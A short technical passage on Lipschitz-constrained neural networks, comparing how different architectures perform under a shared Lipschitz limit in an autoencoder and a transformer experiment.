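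The autoencoder experiment isolates the effect of the architecture better, because an autoencoder can't rescale its output without ruining the reconstruction. With 128 numbers per image and the same limit of 1, the squared error ranged from 0.0034 for the sine–cosine network to 0.0078 for Sandwich. The shared limit can't explain that difference, though the constraints weren't strictly identical because each network learned its own distance. The architecture also matters for a function as simple as the absolute value. A plain two-layer ReLU network with a product bound of 1 can represent only |x|/2, while a CPL layer can represent |x|. According to Brau and colleagues, the direct connection from input to output in such layers is also enough to prove that networks of this kind can approximate general 1-Lipschitz functions.

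The evidence is less clear for the transformer. A Lipschitz constant of 10 seems mild, since two embedding vectors of RMS size 1 at right angles are about 1.4 apart, and exchanging one token for another could therefore still change the scores by an RMS of 14. The experiment imposed a far more restrictive limit, a norm of at most 1 on every matrix, so this surrogate is a likely cause of the poor predictions. But the modified architecture diverged when Newhouse and colleagues trained it without limits, so there is no unconstrained version to compare with. Nobody has yet trained a language model of this size that predicts well and provably has a constant near 10.
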